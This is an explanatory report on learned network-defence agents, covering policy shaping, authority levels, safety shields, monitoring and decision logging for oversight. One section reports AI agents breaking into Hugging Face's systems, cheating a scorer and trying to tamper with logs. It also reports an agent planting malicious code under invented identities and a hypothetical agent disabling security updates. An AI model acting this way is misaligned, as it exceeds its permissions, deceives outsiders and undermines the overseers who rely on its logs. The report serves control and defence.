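Many defenders that researchers call learned depend heavily on human-written parts. KEEP and H-MARL Expert each include a check that stops an agent from giving new orders while it is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched these checks off, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −287 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −282. H-MARL Expert's agents carried out the same actions as before, so its entire drop came from penalties for discarded orders. The gap between the two defenders shrank from 51 points to 4.5. How learned defenders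 rank can therefore depend largely on the code around them.

Human choices about what a learned defender sees and which actions it can take also affect its performance. Singh and colleagues improved a learned defender's reward by 12 percent by giving it a memory of past alerts, and by a further 42 percent by adding signs of malicious files. Rice and colleagues describe another learned defender, HC-MARL, with a hand-written filter that uses signs of compromise to limit its actions. It scored −146 with the filter and −388 without it.

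Behaviour trees make this division of labour easier to see. Each leaf of the tree checks a condition or takes an action, then returns success, failure or still running. A sequence branch continues to its next leaf only after a success, while a fallback branch tries another leaf after a failure. If the leaves are trained policies, an analyst can read only the rules for switching between them. Writing a good tree also takes expert knowledge, as Potteiger and colleagues acknowledge about the one they used to reward their attacker.

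### Policy shaping

An organisation's priorities can change during an attack, and retraining a defender takes time. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, leave the trained policy alone and mix its action probabilities with those of a second policy:

π(a) = (1 − α) · π_trained(a) + α · π_priority(a)

The second policy is a hand-written formula that favours actions protecting a stated priority, which can be confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the trained policy gives restoring the database server a probability of 0.1 and the formula gives it 0.8, setting α to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.45. In the adaptive version, α is 1 when the attacker is disrupting a server that matters to the priority, and 0 otherwise.

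They tested this in a version of CAGE 2 with three important servers that the ordinary reward does not account for. The table shows the results for confidentiality on a network of 16 machines. Lower damage and ordinary scores closer to 0 are better.

| Defender | Steps with a preferred action | Ordinary score | Damage to the three servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |
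| Trained policy alone | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Formula alone, α = 1 | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a large bonus for the priority | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |

Mixing cut the damage by more than half without retraining. Giving the formula full control barely reduced the damage further and produced a worse ordinary score than monitoring alone. Retraining gave the best balance on this small network.

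Mujtaba and colleagues argue that mixing works better on larger networks, where retraining stops producing the preferred actions. With 46 machines, the retrained defender took preferred actions in 55 percent of steps for confidentiality and only 6 percent for availability. But this measure partly reflects how much control the formula has, and is always 100 percent when α is 1, so the damage figures are more informative. For confidentiality, retraining still did about as well as the adaptive method, with damage of 0.32 against 0.31.

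For availability, retraining did fail, with damage of 0.48 against 0.08 for the adaptive method. But the adaptive method's ordinary score was −11,206, much worse than the −8,343 of a defender that only monitored the network. An operator who raises one priority therefore needs to check what happens to the rest of the network. The researchers also chose the priorities and their weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether operators can state their preferences accurately during an attack.

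### Which kind the evidence favours

| Task | What the evidence favours | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing individual responses to scripted attackers | Learned policies | In CAGE 2, the baseline rule could only restore machines; in CAGE 4, a simple alert rule was competitive with a supervisor's help |
| Coordinating responses when the trigger is clear | A hand-written rule over learned specialists | It won against all four attackers that Singh and colleagues tested |
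| Coordinating responses when the trigger is unclear | A learned coordinator | One experiment, against a partly random rule |
| Scheduling patrols of known targets | A solver with a human-written model | The guarantee depends on the model, and the evaluations didn't count prevented attacks |
| Changing priorities during an attack | Mixing in a hand-written formula | It works at once, but can badly harm the rest of the network |
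| Repairing a known fault | A hand-written rule, if people understand the fault | Retraining sometimes works without a diagnosis; nobody has compared the two on the same fault |
| Giving reasons that an analyst can check | A hand-written rule | An attacker can read it too, and no study here tested whether analysts decide better with it |
| Limiting worst-case loss on a network | No fair comparison | These studies trained no attacker against a purely hand-written defender |
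| Language models against reinforcement learning | No fair comparison | The comparison with KEEP covered only two episodes |

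## Deciding what a learned defender may do in a live network

An organisation that installs a learned defender has to decide which actions the defender may take without asking anyone. The answer can vary by action, so a policy unfit to take the factory server offline may still be fit to raise alerts or isolate a laptop.

### Four levels of authority

| Authority | What the defender does | Evidence to ask for first |
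|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Raises alerts and suggests actions | It has passed the checks for faults in the simulator and the score, and staff can live with its false-alarm rate on their own records |
| Act after approval | Prepares an action, which a person approves or rejects | It has also faced attackers trained to beat it |
| Act alone on reversible steps | Carries out actions from a fixed list that staff can quickly undo | Limits outside the policy also block dangerous combinations of actions, and staff have practised undoing each one |
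| Act alone on everything | Carries out any action it has access to | A worst-case guarantee that covers the real network, which none of the defenders tested in CAGE or CyberWheel has |

Requiring human approval for the defender's actions is a weaker safeguard if one analyst has to answer 200 requests a day. An organisation can measure how well approval works by mixing some deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones. If the analysts reject only 12 of 20 wrong recommendations, approval stops about 60 percent of the defender's mistakes.

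An automated defence loses its speed advantage once a person has to approve its actions, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute.

Whether the defender should wait for approval depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that nine alarms in ten are false, that approval takes 20 minutes, and that the approver always decides correctly. Isolating a laptop needlessly costs $50 in lost work, while leaving a real intruder on it for 20 minutes costs $2,000. Acting at once costs an average of 0.9 × $50 = $45 per alarm, and waiting costs 0.1 × $2,000 = $200, so the defender should act without approval. For a factory server, a needless shutdown might cost $40,000, and leaving a real intruder on it for 20 minutes might cost $20,000. Acting at once would then cost an average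 of $36,000 per alarm and waiting $2,000, so the defender should ask first.

These averages assume that false alarms occur by chance. An attacker who can set off the laptop's alarm at will can make the defender keep the laptop offline all day. A cap of three isolations an hour would limit the damage, but the attacker could use up all three before starting the real attack. The defender should therefore call a person when it reaches the cap, instead of doing nothing.

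### Which actions staff can undo

The harm of a wrong action and the time needed to undo it give a rough ranking. For the office network it might look like this:

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Time to undo | Reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | An analyst loses a few minutes | Nothing to undo | Act alone |
| Isolate the laptop | One person stops working | Minutes | Act alone, up to an hourly cap |
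| Restore the laptop from a clean copy | Unsaved work and traces of the intruder disappear | Staff can't fully undo it | Act after approval |
| Isolate the factory server | Production stops | Minutes to reconnect, perhaps hours to restart production | Act after approval |

Reversibility alone isn't enough to justify letting a learned defender take an action. If it isolates the factory server, reconnecting the server is quick but doesn't recover a spoiled batch. Some actions are also harder to reverse than they seem. Deleting a firewall rule normally takes seconds, but the rule may have locked out the administrators who would have to delete it.

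Restoring a machine is a routine move in the CAGE challenges. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, gives system restoration as an example of a destructive or irreversible change that should need human approval. A defender that learned to restore machines freely may do much worse if each restoration must wait 20 minutes for approval. An organisation that plans to require approval should add the same delay to the simulator and retest the defender.

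### What official guidance recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post about this problem in September 2026. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, by its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. (Agentic AI means systems that plan and act by themselves.)

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that agentic defence isn't ready to be relied on. He reasons that automated tools work well when success is clear, as it is for an attacker whose exploit either works or doesn't. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and a failed action can take down the live system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon proposes judging an action by its reach, impact,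 criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports for analysts.

Two of these criteria, reach and predictability, add to the ranking above. Reach distinguishes isolating one laptop from isolating 5,000, even though each isolation is easy to undo. Predictability matters particularly for learned policies, because a small change in the observation can produce a different action.

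Chismon also points out that nobody yet has a dependable way to prove that a "low-risk" action really is low-risk. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* gives his examples of research that would help, such as using AI to prove that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. With that proof, a defender could safely close all other routes. The NCSC is also planning Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive agents. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, Cyber Shield needs AI that is reliable and explainable enough for system owners to authorise significant changes in real time.

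The Australian guidance is more permissive. It limits autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible, and calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes the state of the network, so the two rules conflict unless approving a type of action in advance counts as human approval. That reading seems sensible, because otherwise a defender could do little more on its own than raise alerts. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) in August, which covers the same topic.

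*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a stricter document from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. It deals mainly with agents built on language models, but its advice about authority also applies to a small policy trained in a cyber gym. Although such a policy can't be manipulated by instructions hidden in an email, it can still shut down the wrong server.

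Waiting for approval is also risky, because attackers can keep working in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept brief outages of internet-facing services in exchange for faster patching, and to patch automatically where the risk is acceptably low or staff can easily reverse a bad patch. A board that follows this advice gives less weight to the harm of a needless shutdown, which can justify letting a defender act alone more often.

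### How a shield blocks dangerous combinations

Ranking actions individually misses the serious harm that several reversible actions can do together. Suppose a factory has three controllers and at least one must always be running. The defender can isolate a suspect controller, which takes it out of service until the defender restores it. In each round, the defender isolates one controller, restores one or waits, and then the attacker may take one down.

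A shield is a separate component that blocks any action which could lead to a forbidden state. To build one for the factory, a program can mark states backwards from the forbidden one, using the same method as Hsain and Almuhammadi:

1. Mark every state in which no controller is up.
2. Mark the state with one controller up and the attacker to move, because the attacker can take that controller down.
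3. Look at one controller up with the defender to move. The defender can restore a second controller, which leaves two up and the attacker to move. That state isn't marked, so this one stays unmarked too.
4. Look at two controllers up with the attacker to move. The attacker can reduce the number to one, but then it is the defender's turn, which step 3 left unmarked. No other state needs a mark, so the program stops.

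The shield allows only actions that lead to unmarked states:

| Controllers up on the defender's turn | Isolate one | Wait | Restore one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Nothing to restore |
| 2 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

When two controllers are running, the shield blocks the defender from isolating either one, because the attacker could take down the other before the defender's next turn. Isolating one would not break a rule by itself, since the other would still be running.

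*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) compares this kind of planning to driving towards a cliff, where the car has to brake long before it reaches the edge. In the paper, a shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the policy's choice and replace it only if it is unsafe. Either way, a program builds the shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, without analysing the neural network. The shield therefore stays valid when the policy is retrained, whereas a formal proof about the network itself would not.

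The model must allow for everything the real attacker can do, but the more it lets the attacker do, the fewer actions the shield leaves the defender. Hsain and Almuhammadi built shields for a five-machine network. The shields had to keep at least three machines active and ensure that the attacker never held or destroyed both the database and its backup. The shield allowed an average of 72 percent of the defender's actions when the attacker could make at most two attempts to destroy a machine, and 46 percent when there was no limit on such attempts.

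### When the model of the attacker is wrong

Suppose the factory's attacker can in fact take down two controllers in a round. When three are up, the shield still lets the defender isolate one, and the attacker can then take down the other two. Waiting only delays the failure, because the attacker can take down two of the three, and after the defender restores one, the attacker can take down both that are up.

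Repeating the backward calculation with this stronger attacker marks every state, so no shield could protect the factory. Adding controllers wouldn't help either, because the attacker takes down two for each one the defender restores. The factory would have to change something else, such as letting the defender restore two controllers at once. A safe defence would then exist, but only if the defender never isolates a controller.

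The shield also needs an accurate count of the running controllers. If one has failed without an alarm, the shield may count three when only two are running, and allow the defender to isolate another.

Some shields are probabilistic and block only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that crosses slippery ground near lava with a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. In a second task, where an opponent tries to catch the agent, the shield is designed for the worst case and the threshold is 0. Network defence is closer to the second task, because an attacker can deliberately seek out the rare failures that a threshold of 0.001 would allow.

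A shield can also learn its model from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that is updated as new data arrive, and reports a trade-off between staying safe and exploring enough to learn. Updating could help when a network changes on its own. It is riskier against a patient attacker, who might take down one controller at a time for months, so that the shield learns to expect single failures, and then take down two at once.

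### Agents that acted against real systems

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. The agents soon found a way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Some also tried to tamper with logs.

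The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, as Alspach (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told it to do this. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

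If the maintainer had given in, the agent might have achieved its objective by deceiving someone who had no part in the test. A strategy can succeed at its task and still be unacceptable, and neither its score nor its exploitability will show this. Defensive tasks carry the same risk. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. A defender might also stop an intrusion by attacking the computer it came from, which could belong to another victim.

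The risk is much smaller for a policy with a fixed list of actions, such as a CAGE 2 defender, which has no action for writing to a stranger. A language-model agent that can run any command has no such list, so someone has to impose limits from outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes interim advice that the NCSC published in August after several such incidents. The NCSC warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model, and recommends blocking network connections by default and being able to halt an agent immediately.

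### Monitoring and fallback

A defender's test results apply to the network and attackers in those tests, and both change. Staff should watch for new kinds of machine, attack techniques that the simulator lacked, and changes in how often the defender takes each action. They should also review every action that the shield blocks or an analyst rejects, because a sudden rise in such actions may mean that the policy is encountering situations that weren't in its training.

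The assumptions behind a shield are especially easy to monitor. For example, if a shield assumes that an attacker can take down at most one controller per round, losing two in one round means that the assumption is wrong and the shield's guarantee no longer holds. That warning may come too late, so it is better to watch for near misses, such as two controllers failing within a few minutes of each other.

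This kind of monitoring is better at catching accidental changes than deliberate ones. An attacker who knows that 20 isolations in a day will trigger a review can try to cause only 19.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when something looks wrong. This suits an agent that approves invoices, but it is a poor rule for a network defender because an attacker who can confuse the defender could then switch it off. It is safer to suspend the learned policy and continue with a short set of fixed rules, such as isolating any laptop with confirmed malware and calling an analyst about everything else.

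The fallback needn't be much worse than the learned policy, since a simple alert rule did about as well as the leading learned defenders in one CAGE 4 comparison. But it needs its own tests, because attackers may find fixed rules easier to predict and may trigger the fallback on purpose. It should also run on a separate machine with its own access to the alarms, so that one failure doesn't disable both the learned policy and the fallback.

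### Retesting and widening authority

Retraining the defender is a reason to repeat the tests, including the search for new attackers. So is changing the code around the policy, since the CAGE 4 defenders' scores fell sharply without a check for busy agents. If the defender uses a language model that a supplier updates, the organisation should stay on one version and test each new one before switching.

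A new version can first run in advise-only mode beside the old one. Staff compare the two, then give the new version authority over one type of action at a time, and keep the old version ready in case they need to go back.

This trial can create too much confidence. If analysts check 300 recommendations and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, provided that future cases resemble those 300, but an attacker will look for cases that don't. The trial also can't show how an attacker would have responded to the new version's actions, because the defender never carried them out. A clean record is good evidence about false alarms and disruption to users, but a decision to widen the defender's authority should also rest on new tests with trained attackers.

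Someone needs the power to stop a learned defender before it is deployed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Under the same guidance, an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. A short action list and a shield help contain the agent even when nobody can explain its policy.

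### What to record

After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what the defender did and why. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants answered, including which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. For a learned network defender, a useful record of each decision would contain:

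- the versions of the policy, the shield and the fallback rules
- the observation that the policy received
- the action it chose, and the probability it gave to each alternative
- whether the shield changed the action, and who approved it
- whether the network carried out the action, and how long staff took to undo it if it was wrong

The defender should have no way to edit these records, especially given the attempted tampering in July. The probabilities matter because some policies, including KEEP, choose their actions partly at random. If an investigator replays the same observation and gets a different action, the probabilities show whether the original choice was unlikely or one the policy would make most of the time.
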